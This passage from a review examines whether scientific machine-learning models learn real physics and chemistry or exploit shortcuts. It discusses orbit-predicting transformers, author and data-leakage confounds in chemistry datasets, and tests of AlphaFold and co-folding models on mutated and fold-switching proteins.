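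### Continuous coordinates and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to choices in the design of the network. One of these choices was to divide space into intervals and represent each as a separate token. An untrained transformer has no information about which intervals are close together, so it has to learn this from data. In the published network, the direction in the token representations that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86. Points on a circle were represented as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents space this poorly cannot calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

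They then measured how the quality of this map depends on the amount of data, using small transformers that predicted a point swinging back and forth. With $V$ different tokens and $D$ tokens of training data, the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, adding data helped less and less, but cutting the number to 128 greatly improved the map.

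This explanation may be incomplete, because the fit describes only the first stage of the network, and later layers could build a better map from that stage's output. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have handled the coordinates well enough to do so.

The alternative to tokens is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up as the network fed its predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every training set size they tried.

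When this network could use 100 positions, linear probes still recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse more accurately (R² of about 0.998) than the Newtonian force (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, a probe recovered the force more accurately (R² of 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

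Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_i}{r_i^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, as in the data of Liu and colleagues. If the planet moves from $(0.9801, -0.1987)$ to $(1, 0)$, the formula gives its next position as $(0.9799, 0.1987)$. The correct position is $(0.9801, 0.1987)$. A network given only two positions has all the inputs this formula needs but little data for fitting an ellipse.

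Two positions are enough for the short-memory, "Newtonian" network only because $GM$ was 1 in every simulated system. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in the data of Vafa and colleagues, the network would need at least a third position to determine how strongly the path bends. It would also fail the test of halving the sun's mass. It has no input for the mass and was trained on only one value, so it would keep a planet on its old circle, just as a curve-fitting network would. A sudden push to the planet would be a fairer way to tell the two networks apart. Two positions after the push, the short-memory network would have all the information it needs, while the other network's input would still include points from two different ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force law would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

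The network that encoded ellipses made better long-range forecasts, because averaging over many positions makes it less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues could choose a memory of two positions because they already knew that the law of motion involves only the present position and velocity. They consider this a mild assumption. It is milder than the one in an earlier study, cited by Vafa and colleagues, which recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. But for a system with unknown laws, researchers would have to guess how much of the past matters.

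### Whether fine-tuning hides what a network knows

The inductive bias probe changes the network it tests. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can destroy the knowledge the test is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activity without changing the network. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force much easier to read.

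Internò and colleagues then found that fine-tuning had mostly changed the deeper layers, where speed and distance from the star became harder to read but mass did not. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. But Vafa and colleagues describe the data for their larger test as covering stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a single mass would not explain the strange formulas from that test.

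The case for a hidden Newtonian model has gaps as well. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force. The probe's readings for Venus had a correlation of only about 0.4, and those for Uranus were off by about 70% on average. The best formula symbolic regression found for the probe's output was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover term made of sines. The controls also omit an untrained transformer, which would have shown how much of the force a linear probe can pick up from any complicated processing of the positions.

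Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a simulation of exploding stars that networks had predicted poorly, a linear probe could not recover the internal energy (the average error was 140%). Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the energy during the fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because people use large pretrained networks by adapting them to new tasks. Their result matters more to users than the linear probe's, but the two are compatible. The network may hold a good deal of information about force and still produce nonsense when someone fine-tunes it on a small dataset.

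### Whether a network uses what a probe can read

A network may not use information that a linear probe can read from it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether a network used a planet's energy by replacing the part of its activity that encodes the energy with the value from a different orbit. A probe could read the energy with an R² of 0.80, but the swap had almost no effect on the predicted next state (the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.02). They got the same result for pendulums, electrical circuits and waves.

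However, a network that knows a planet's position and velocity does not need its energy to predict the next step, whereas the force directly determines how the path bends. The finding about energy therefore does not show that the short-memory network of Liu and colleagues leaves the force unused. Swapping in the force from another orbit and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly would show whether the network uses the force. Li and colleagues did the equivalent for Othello, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the board a probe reads and the move the network predicts depend on almost entirely separate parts of the network's activity, which suggests a weak causal link between them.

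### Larger models

These orbit networks are all small by 2026 standards, and the experiments do not show what a much larger network would learn from the same data. Video models offer a partial comparison. According to *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), models trained only to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees, and a model may have learned a law even if its video looks wrong.

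Language models are far larger than the transformers trained on orbits, but their training data includes descriptions of Newton's law of gravitation, so testing them can show whether they recognize and apply a law, not whether they can discover it from orbits. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without telling the models that the ten numbers were forces. The models had to predict the numbers for the other 440 moments, and most of their predictions were poor.

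To rule out recall, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as gravity that fades unusually fast or a force that periodically reverses. Over several rounds, the model releases test particles and observes their motion. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, the program's error must be below 10% of the variation in the particles' paths, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 from another language model using a marking scheme written by people. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five. Both models tended to fail in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

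GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the eleven models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for its explanations, but its lead over GPT-5.5 (0.61 against 0.59) was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling after the fourth round of experiments, but its explanations did not improve significantly. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 started behind, but its predictions and explanations both kept improving until the sixteenth and last round, and it did better with experiments it had chosen than with random ones.

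## What can be predicted without the chemistry

Chemists rarely have a formula like Newton's law to compare with a model that predicts a property such as the efficiency of a new solar cell material. But they can give a second model only information that should be irrelevant, and see how close its score comes to the full model's.

If the second model does nearly as well as the full model, and both do much better than a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average, the full model's score is not evidence that it learned chemistry. To find out whether the full model used the irrelevant clue, researchers still have to break the link between the clue and the answer, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.

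An early example is a model that predicted the yields of reactions joining carbon to nitrogen. Chuang and Keiser (2018), in *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, argued that the original tests could not distinguish this model from one trained on random numbers instead of chemical features. The 3,955 reactions were combinations of a limited set of ingredients, so each ingredient appeared in both the training and the test data. A random number is then enough to identify an ingredient, and a model can learn that the ingredient usually gives a poor yield without any information about its chemistry. The original team replied in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* that chemical features did significantly better than random numbers in predictions outside the training sample. Chuang and Keiser made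 the general case for such tests in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*.

### Guessing who made a material

Jablonka applied the idea to published data on materials, with each publication's authors, journal and year as the irrelevant information. Research groups specialise, and results in a field tend to improve over time, so these details can be linked to a material's properties. Some materials even have a laboratory in their name, such as UiO-66, where "UiO" stands for the University of Oslo.

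For each of five tasks, Jablonka trained three models. The conventional model predicts a property $y$ from descriptors $x$, which are numbers describing the material's composition or structure. A second model uses the same descriptors to guess the publication details, $\hat{m}(x)$. The third, the proxy model, predicts the property from these guesses alone:

$$x \;\to\; \hat{m}(x) \;\to\; \hat{y}.$$

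The proxy uses guesses of the authors' names because a conventional model does not receive the names either. Such a model could use them only by inferring them from the descriptors.

| Task | Entries | Result of the proxy model |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals): is the material among the 10% most heat-resistant? | 3,131 | 90.1% correct, against 92.3% for the conventional model |
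| Metal-organic frameworks: does the structure survive removal of the solvent? | 2,179 | 65.5% correct, better than simple baselines but worse than the conventional model |
| Perovskite solar cells: is the cell among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | 90.0% correct, against 89.9% for the conventional model |
| Light emitters for OLED screens: at what wavelength do they shine most strongly? | 2,119 | Error between that of the conventional model and that of always predicting the average |
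| Battery materials: what is their capacity? | 33,701 | No better than always predicting the average |

The two closest matches are weaker evidence than they look. A model that always answers "no" when asked whether a material is in the top 10% is right about 90% of the time. Jablonka's trivial baseline guessed at random in the proportions found in the training data, which gives an accuracy of about $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. For solar cells, neither the proxy nor the conventional model did better than a constant "no". For heat resistance, the conventional model beat a constant "no", but the proxy gained almost nothing over it. Jablonka acknowledges that the effect depends on the measure, and that for heat resistance it shrinks or vanishes under some measures.

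The result for solvent removal is more robust, since the proxy beat the simple baselines on every measure Jablonka tried. The descriptors also contain much information about authorship. For the light emitters, the second model identified authors among the 1,000 most prolific with 55% accuracy. The second model was less successful with batteries, where the proxy failed completely. Jablonka concludes that such shortcuts are not inevitable and depend on the field and on how researchers assembled the data.

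### Recognising a chemist's style

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) report a larger test from drug chemistry. They recall a meeting at which an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and said, "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule." To see whether a model could do the same, they trained a classifier to predict a molecule's author from its fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small groups of atoms the molecule contains. The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements of how molecules act on proteins, and covered the 1,815 authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules each.

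The classifier's top prediction was one of the paper's authors for 27% of the test molecules, and its top five included one for 60%. A dummy model based only on how often each author occurs scored 0.15% with five predictions. The test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules, which made it harder to succeed by matching a molecule to another from the same series.

A second model then predicted whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Its inputs were a code for the protein and the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities, but not the molecule's fingerprint. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, was 0.652, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same type of model scored 0.656 with the fingerprint instead of the author probabilities. The gap was a little wider on average precision, which gives more weight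 to the top of the ranking. The model scored 0.399 with the author probabilities and 0.430 with the fingerprint, compared with 0.249 for guessing.

A model can predict a molecule's activity from its author's style because chemists tend to work repeatedly on the same targets. Carrie Haskell-Luevano, the most recognisable author in the dataset, publishes unusual ring-shaped molecules that bind to melanocortin receptors, and the classifier ranked Haskell-Luevano first for 75.5% of the test molecules by this author. A model that recognises this style can predict activity against those receptors without identifying which part of the molecule binds to them.

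However, the author probabilities still contain chemical information, because the classifier computed them from the fingerprint. Blevins and Quigley trained simple probes to recover individual fingerprint entries from the probabilities, with a median AUROC of about 0.9. Their "author-only" model therefore received an imprecise description of the molecule and may have learned some real chemistry from it. The same objection applies to Jablonka's proxies, though for the light emitters the true publication details worked about as well as the guessed ones. Blevins and Quigley do show that the dataset barely separates author identity from chemistry, so either could explain a good score on it.

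The fingerprint model was also deliberately simple and had a modest score, so authorship may not account for the results of much better models. It is unclear how much the protein's code contributes by itself. The paper's main table lists a model that used this code and the molecule's weight, with an AUROC of 0.517, but the appendix describes the same model as using the weight alone. Some proteins have far more active molecules on record than others, so a model given only the protein might do better than chance.

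### Near-copies in the data on drug binding

Drug designers also want to know how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. They express this affinity as a pK value, where each increase of 1 means tenfold stronger binding. The standard training set, PDBbind, contains about 19,400 complexes, or structures of a protein with its ligand in place. The usual test set, CASF-2016, contains 285.

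*Learning protein-ligand binding affinity with atomic environment vectors* (2021) reported a correlation of 0.74 between predicted and measured affinities on CASF-2016 for a network that received only the ligand. Without the protein as input, the network could not work out how the two fit together. Adding the protein improved the predictions, but less than one might expect. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* (2023) notes that all the proteins and a third of the ligands in the test set also occur in the training data, although the exact complexes do not. Researchers call this kind of overlap data leakage, because information about the test answers reaches the model during training.

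Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, measured the overlap between training and test complexes by comparing protein shapes, the ligands' chemical structures and their positions in the binding pocket. They found close matches in the training data for 49% of the test complexes. They then created a training set called PDBbind CleanSplit by removing these matches and many near-duplicates within the training data, which together made up about 12% of the training complexes.

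They also wrote a lookup program that averages the affinities of the five most similar training complexes, to show what memorisation alone can achieve. The table gives root-mean-square errors on CASF-2016, in pK units, before and after the cleaning. Pafnucy is a network from 2018, and GEMS is the team's own.

| Method | Full PDBbind | CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
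| Average of the five complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

On the cleaned data, Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of 11 in binding strength to a factor of 30, and most of its advantage over the lookup program disappeared. Another published model, GenScore, lost much less accuracy, with a typical error of about a factor of 23 (1.362 log units).

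GEMS held up best. On the 144 test complexes that had no close match even before the cleaning, its error was 1.483 after training on the full data and 1.367 after training on CleanSplit. This improvement with fewer examples is good evidence that the near-copies had encouraged memorisation. But the first version of GEMS had scored much worse on CleanSplit, and Graber and colleagues reworked the design before it reached these figures. They chose among variants by validation performance, but the benchmark may still have influenced the redesign.

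Graber and colleagues infer from the last row of the table that GEMS genuinely understands how proteins and ligands interact, since its predictions become inaccurate without the protein, but the results support a weaker claim. Including the protein reduces the error by 0.26 on the cleaned data, compared with 0.20 on the full data, so the ligand alone still accounts for much of the performance. A model could also use the protein only to recognise its family. Altering the binding site, as other researchers have done with co-folding models, tests more directly whether a model uses the interaction.

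The cleaning rule removed a similar training complex only if its affinity was within 1 pK unit of the test complex's. Graber and colleagues deliberately kept similar complexes with different affinities because they show how a small change can alter binding. A lookup program therefore lost the similar complexes that would have given it accurate predictions and kept those that would mislead it, which probably exaggerates the fall in its score. The rule also allowed the same protein to stay in the training data with a different ligand, so success on CleanSplit does not show that a model can predict affinity for new proteins.

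*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which shares an author with the CleanSplit study, tested that separately. It selected seven proteins and removed every complex with a similar binding pocket from the training data. GEMS and GenScore still did well on CASF-2016, but consistently worse on the withheld proteins.

### Familiar protein families

Newer co-folding models, such as Boltz-2 and Nesso-1, predict affinity as well as structure. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examined how their accuracy depends on the number of related proteins in PDBbind. The correlation between Nesso-1's predictions and the measurements was about 0.1 for proteins with no relatives in PDBbind and about 0.5 for families with more than 300 structures there. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used only the ligand's fingerprint and the protein's overall amino acid composition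 showed no such rise when its training data excluded the family being tested. On families with at most five structures, its correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1.

A model trained on the protein alone predicts the same affinity for every ligand of a given protein, so it cannot rank drug candidates for that protein. Its correlation was still about 0.64 on randomly chosen test cases, higher than the co-folding models' 0.59, but fell to between 0.25 and 0.33 when whole protein families were missing from its training data. Much of the score on a random split can therefore come from learning which families tend to bind strongly.

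Nesso-1's dependence on family size persisted when the researchers considered only proteins whose exact sequence occurred once in the data, so repeated proteins do not explain it. But family size is only a stand-in for what a model saw in training. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate memorisation from other reasons proteins in small families might be harder to predict.

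### Splitting by author, similarity or date

Blevins and Quigley recommend author-disjoint splits, in which no author has molecules in both the training and the test data. A model that scores as well on such a split cannot have relied on recognising individual authors. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because new authors also bring unfamiliar molecules and targets, which would make the task harder even for a model that had learned real chemistry. The split also does not exclude near-copies, since competing laboratories often make close variants of the same drug. Blevins and Quigley do not report any scores on author-disjoint splits. They also suggest publishing the score of a model given only the source of each measurement, to show how much the source alone can explain.

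Splitting data by similarity limits memorisation, but only for the kind of similarity that researchers measure. The ChEMBL study separated molecules by their core structure, and the author clue remained. In another standard affinity test, no test protein has a sequence more than 30% identical to that of any training protein. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that the ligand's molecular weight alone gives a correlation of 0.44 on this test, which matches or beats much of the leaderboard. Weight is somewhat relevant, since a larger molecule can make more contacts with the protein, but it contains no information about fit. The best published model reached 0.73, so it must have learned considerably more than weight.

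Keeping similar complexes from appearing in both the training and test data can also improve the models. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), the correlations of several published models fell by 0.10 to 0.20 on a stricter split of PDBbind. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), which introduced this split, found that models retrained on it generally did much better on an independent set of complexes.

The equivalent test for reactions withholds every reaction that contains a particular ingredient, so a label that only identifies that ingredient can't help predict the yields. The group that built the original yield model adopted this test after the exchange with Chuang and Keiser. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) found that chemical features reduced the error for unseen additives by only 2–6% compared with random features. In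 a second dataset, of 740 reactions, chemical features made no significant difference.

The small gain still reflected real chemistry. Żurański and colleagues traced it to features of the additives, the most important of which described a single carbon atom. Additives with a hydrogen on that atom tended to poison the reaction, which led to the hypothesis that the palladium catalyst was breaking them down. In laboratory experiments, one of the expected breakdown products severely inhibited the reaction.

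Errors from tests that withhold one ingredient at a time can be hard to compare. Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026) point out in *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* that many datasets cover only some of the possible combinations. Withholding one ingredient may therefore remove a handful of reactions, while withholding another removes a large part of the data. The difficulty of each test also depends on how closely the withheld ingredient resembles the remaining ones.

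Splitting data by date, with older data for training and newer data for testing, comes closest to how people use these models. But laboratories continue to work on the same proteins and families of molecules, so new data can still contain near-copies of old data. Trends in the training data can also continue into the test data. If solar cells improve every year, a model that recognises recent recipes will predict high efficiencies for the next ones and will often be right.

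Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues included one test of this kind, with 643 compounds measured against a single protein. The compound data appeared after every documented training cutoff, although two structures from the protein's family were already public. Nesso-1's ranking of the compounds correlated with the measured ranking at 0.486, and Boltz-2's at 0.395. Ranking by molecular weight gave a correlation of 0.469.

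## Protein structure predictors given altered or unfamiliar proteins

Splitting data by author, similarity or date changes which molecules are in the test set, but all of them are still real molecules. In an altered-input test, researchers change an input so that the true answer must change, then check whether the prediction changes accordingly. For example, they can replace the amino acids that hold a drug in its binding site. A model that represents the forces between protein and drug should then predict a different position for the drug or report lower confidence, while a model that relies on where drugs usually sit in that protein will leave the drug where it was.

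### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran such tests on four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. All four models put ATP in roughly the right position, with errors ranging from 0.2 ångströms (Å) for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, and researchers usually count a ligand's position as correct if the error is below 2 Å.

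Masters and colleagues then changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. One version replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. A third swapped each amino acid for one with a very different size and polarity. The team also altered the ligands, replacing ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups. In a second enzyme, they added methyl groups to glucose one by one, which makes it bulkier and removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds. They checked their expectations by running a physics-based simulation of each altered complex to estimate how often the ligand would stay bound.

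| Complex | Bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unchanged | 61% | All place ATP in the site |
| Binding site changed to glycine | 42% | All keep ATP in place |
| Binding site changed to phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 keep ATP in the site; the others shift it but still favour the site |
| Binding site changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All keep ATP in the site |
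| ATP with a positive tail | 0% | Little change at first; with three positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 move it partly out |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 moves it out; the others barely change |
| Glucose with three or more methyl groups | 0% | Chai-1 keeps it out; AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually move it out; Boltz-1 responds least |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which the mutations leave intact. ATP stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so predicting that it stays in place is defensible. That defense doesn't apply when phenylalanine fills the pocket, and several of the predicted structures contained overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded as expected to the first methyl group on glucose, but in their own simulation glucose with that change stayed bound 81%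 of the time. Chai-1 seems to have responded too strongly to this change, although it didn't respond to the much larger change to ATP's charge.

The models' training data included the CDK2 complex, so Masters and colleagues repeated the binding-site tests on MEK1, an enzyme whose complex with a particular inhibitor was in none of the training sets. RoseTTAFold failed to place the inhibitor correctly even in the unchanged protein. The other three models placed it correctly and kept it in the same position after every mutation.

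A larger test used AlphaFold 3 and the 285 complexes of CASF-2016. After each kind of mutation, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in place. High confidence did not distinguish believable predictions from unbelievable ones. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, the ligand was in its original position in 78% of the unchanged complexes and in 42% to 52% of the mutated ones. In their review *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, Lu and Huang (2026) note that confidence also did not fall substantially after mutations that reversed charges in the protein, which should have stopped it from binding the negatively charged ATP.

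Masters and colleagues suggest an explanation. Changing eleven amino acids in a chain of about 300 hardly affects a search for related proteins, so the model probably receives the same multiple sequence alignment and the same templates (known structures of similar proteins) as before. Most of its input therefore still describes a protein that binds ATP.

### Sequences that should no longer fold

Much larger changes to the sequence often leave AlphaFold 3's prediction intact too. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) took 100 single-chain proteins and 100 complexes of several chains, all with structures released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. Fifty in each group had no close relative in the training data. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids. They chose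 disruptive swaps, such as a large, water-loving amino acid for a small, oily one, and favoured the middle of the chain, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core. In a separate series, they deleted between 1% and 10% of the amino acids.

They compared each result with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the original protein to see how much the prediction changed. Their main measure was the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same overall fold. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, single chains still had the same predicted fold on average, as did more than 40% of complexes. Most single chains also kept their predicted fold after losing 10% of their amino acids. Contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half no longer matched the original prediction after 20% of the amino acids had changed.

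AlphaFold 3's average confidence fell slowly as more amino acids were replaced, from 0.73 with 5% replaced to 0.62 with 20%, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. Deletions lowered it faster, from 0.76 with 1% of the amino acids missing to 0.48 with 10%.

Proteins with close relatives in the training data were no more resistant to mutation than the others, so AlphaFold 3 was not simply copying a relative with a similar sequence. But it was more confident about single chains whose shape closely resembled their best match in the training data (correlation 0.39). Sequence similarity to that match made no difference (0.03). Feldman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that confidence partly reflects familiarity. However, shape similarity explains only about 15% of the variation in confidence, and common shapes may simply be easier to predict.

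Feldman and colleagues gave the same single chains to ESMFold, which uses a language model trained on protein sequences and needs no alignment. Its predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% mutation. For one protein with 40% of its amino acids replaced, the TM-score was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. This suggests that the alignment keeps AlphaFold 3's prediction stable. In the main experiment with replaced amino acids, AlphaFold 3 received the mutated sequence with the original protein's alignment. But when the researchers built a new alignment for every mutant, the predictions changed slightly less, if anything. Presumably, a search using a sequence still 60% identical to the original finds much the same relatives.

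ESMFold's sensitivity to mutations does not show that it models physics better. It is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins, and nobody has checked whether the altered structures it predicts are right. AlphaFold 3's predictions for the mutants are also untested, because Feldman and colleagues did not make the proteins in a laboratory. They think a few lightly mutated proteins might tolerate the changes, but consider it very unlikely that this explains the results at 20% to 70% mutation.

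### Proteins with two shapes

Structure predictors can be tested on fold-switching proteins, whose shapes are already known from experiments. Each takes two different shapes, often in response to its surroundings. The tail of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, is a bundle of helices until the protein binds to a particular stretch of DNA and to the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The tail then refolds into strands that lie side by side.

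Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 fold-switching proteins whose two shapes were both probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, and mostly probably in AlphaFold 3's too. A method succeeded on a protein if at least one prediction came close to each shape. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on only seven, even though the researchers supplied as many of the proteins' binding molecules as they could. The best method, AF-Cluster, which sorts the alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group separately, succeeded on 18. Together, the methods produced more than 280,000 models and found both shapes of 32 proteins (35%). If AlphaFold memorises structures, it does so incompletely, since it failed to produce both shapes of most of these proteins despite probably having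 trained on them.

Confidence scores made it harder to choose between models. About 30% of AF-Cluster's models matched neither known shape, but among the models ranked highest by confidence, nearly 70% matched neither.

Chakravarty and colleagues then tried seven proteins for which at least one shape was not in the training data. Another 280,000 or so models yielded one success, for a relative of RfaH. The drop from 35% to one in seven is weak evidence by itself, because a true success rate of 35% would still produce at most one success in seven attempts about 23% of the time. Five of the seven were relatives of RfaH, and another, BCCIPα, may not switch at all.

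About 80% of the sequence of the human protein BCCIPα is identical to that of another human protein, BCCIPβ, but experiments show that the two have completely different shapes. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both give BCCIPα the shape of BCCIPβ, which was probably in their training data. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes the same error for pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune protein. Both versions of AlphaFold predict with high confidence that it has the shape of the finished protein.

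### Retraining without the second shape

To look for memorisation in AlphaFold 2, Chakravarty and colleagues gave it the sequence of RfaH's tail with no alignment, and ran it without feeding its output back in for further passes. All 25 predictions were helical, although experiments show that the tail on its own folds into strands. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 had probably memorised the helical structure from complete RfaH.

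But CFold, a network that had never trained on that structure, also predicts helices from the tail's sequence alone, according to Lee and Porter (2026) in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. A network of this kind may therefore predict helices based on the sequence itself, without having memorized RfaH.

If the training data contained the answer, querying a network cannot show whether it recalled the answer or worked it out, because the output is the same either way. Retraining the network without the answer makes recall impossible, so any success must come from something else.

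Bryant and Noé built CFold by retraining AlphaFold 2's architecture on data that excluded the alternative shapes of proteins. CFold still predicted 57% of these alternatives correctly, mostly where the change in shape was small or moderate. The architecture can therefore predict some shapes that were not in its training data.

CFold had much less success with fold switchers. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested it on eight of them. CFold's training data contained one shape of each protein and the second shape of only one. With complete alignments, or random samples from them, CFold predicted all the shapes it had trained on and none of the other seven. Schafer and Porter then thinned the alignments in other ways, generating between 1,300 and 4,300 structures per protein in total. This produced one of the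 seven missing shapes, for a bacterial clock protein, with high confidence and a TM-score above 0.6 but below the threshold of 0.8 that Bryant and Noé used. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, finds both shapes of seven of the eight proteins.

CFold also trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2, a little over 50,000 compared with more than 100,000, so it may have learned less about folding in general. Schafer and Porter consider this unlikely because an earlier study found that the architecture performs nearly as well with 10,000 structures. But that result was about general performance, and rare changes of fold might need more data. Schafer and Porter acknowledge that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except the second shapes of these proteins, which would take a great deal of computing power.

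Porter is an author of all four papers on fold switching, and the group that developed AF-Cluster disagrees with their conclusion. According to Lee and Porter, Wayment-Steele and colleagues had identified 12 groups of sequences from which AlphaFold 2 predicted a known shape of RfaH or of Mad2, a protein involved in cell division, at least half the time. Shuffling the columns of these small alignments, which should destroy the matched mutations between positions, made correct predictions less frequent. Wayment-Steele and colleagues inferred that AlphaFold 2 had used the matched mutations to determine the shape. Lee and Porter ran CFold on the same 12 groups, and none of the 1,200 structures it predicted matched an experimental structure.

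Both results could be right. The matched mutations may help AlphaFold 2 retrieve a shape it learned in training, even if they contain too little information to build the shape from scratch. Shuffling the columns would remove that cue too.

Lee and Porter also mention recent work in which changing one to three particular amino acids switched AlphaFold's prediction between two shapes, though the switch did not always match the real protein's behavior. AlphaFold can be insensitive to changes in 40% of a sequence yet respond strongly to changes at a few positions that it associates with a certain shape.

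### Whether AlphaFold learned an energy function

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low free energy. A program can't find that shape by calculating the energy of every possible arrangement, because there are too many. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment of related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. On their account, it then refines the structure by moving towards lower energy.

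They tested this by removing the alignment. For each of 133 proteins, they had thousands of decoys, computer-generated structures that range from nearly right to badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and one decoy as a template. To prevent it from using the decoy's sequence, they removed the decoy's amino acid labels and most of its side-chain atoms. They then calculated a score from AlphaFold 2's confidence and how closely its output matched the decoy.

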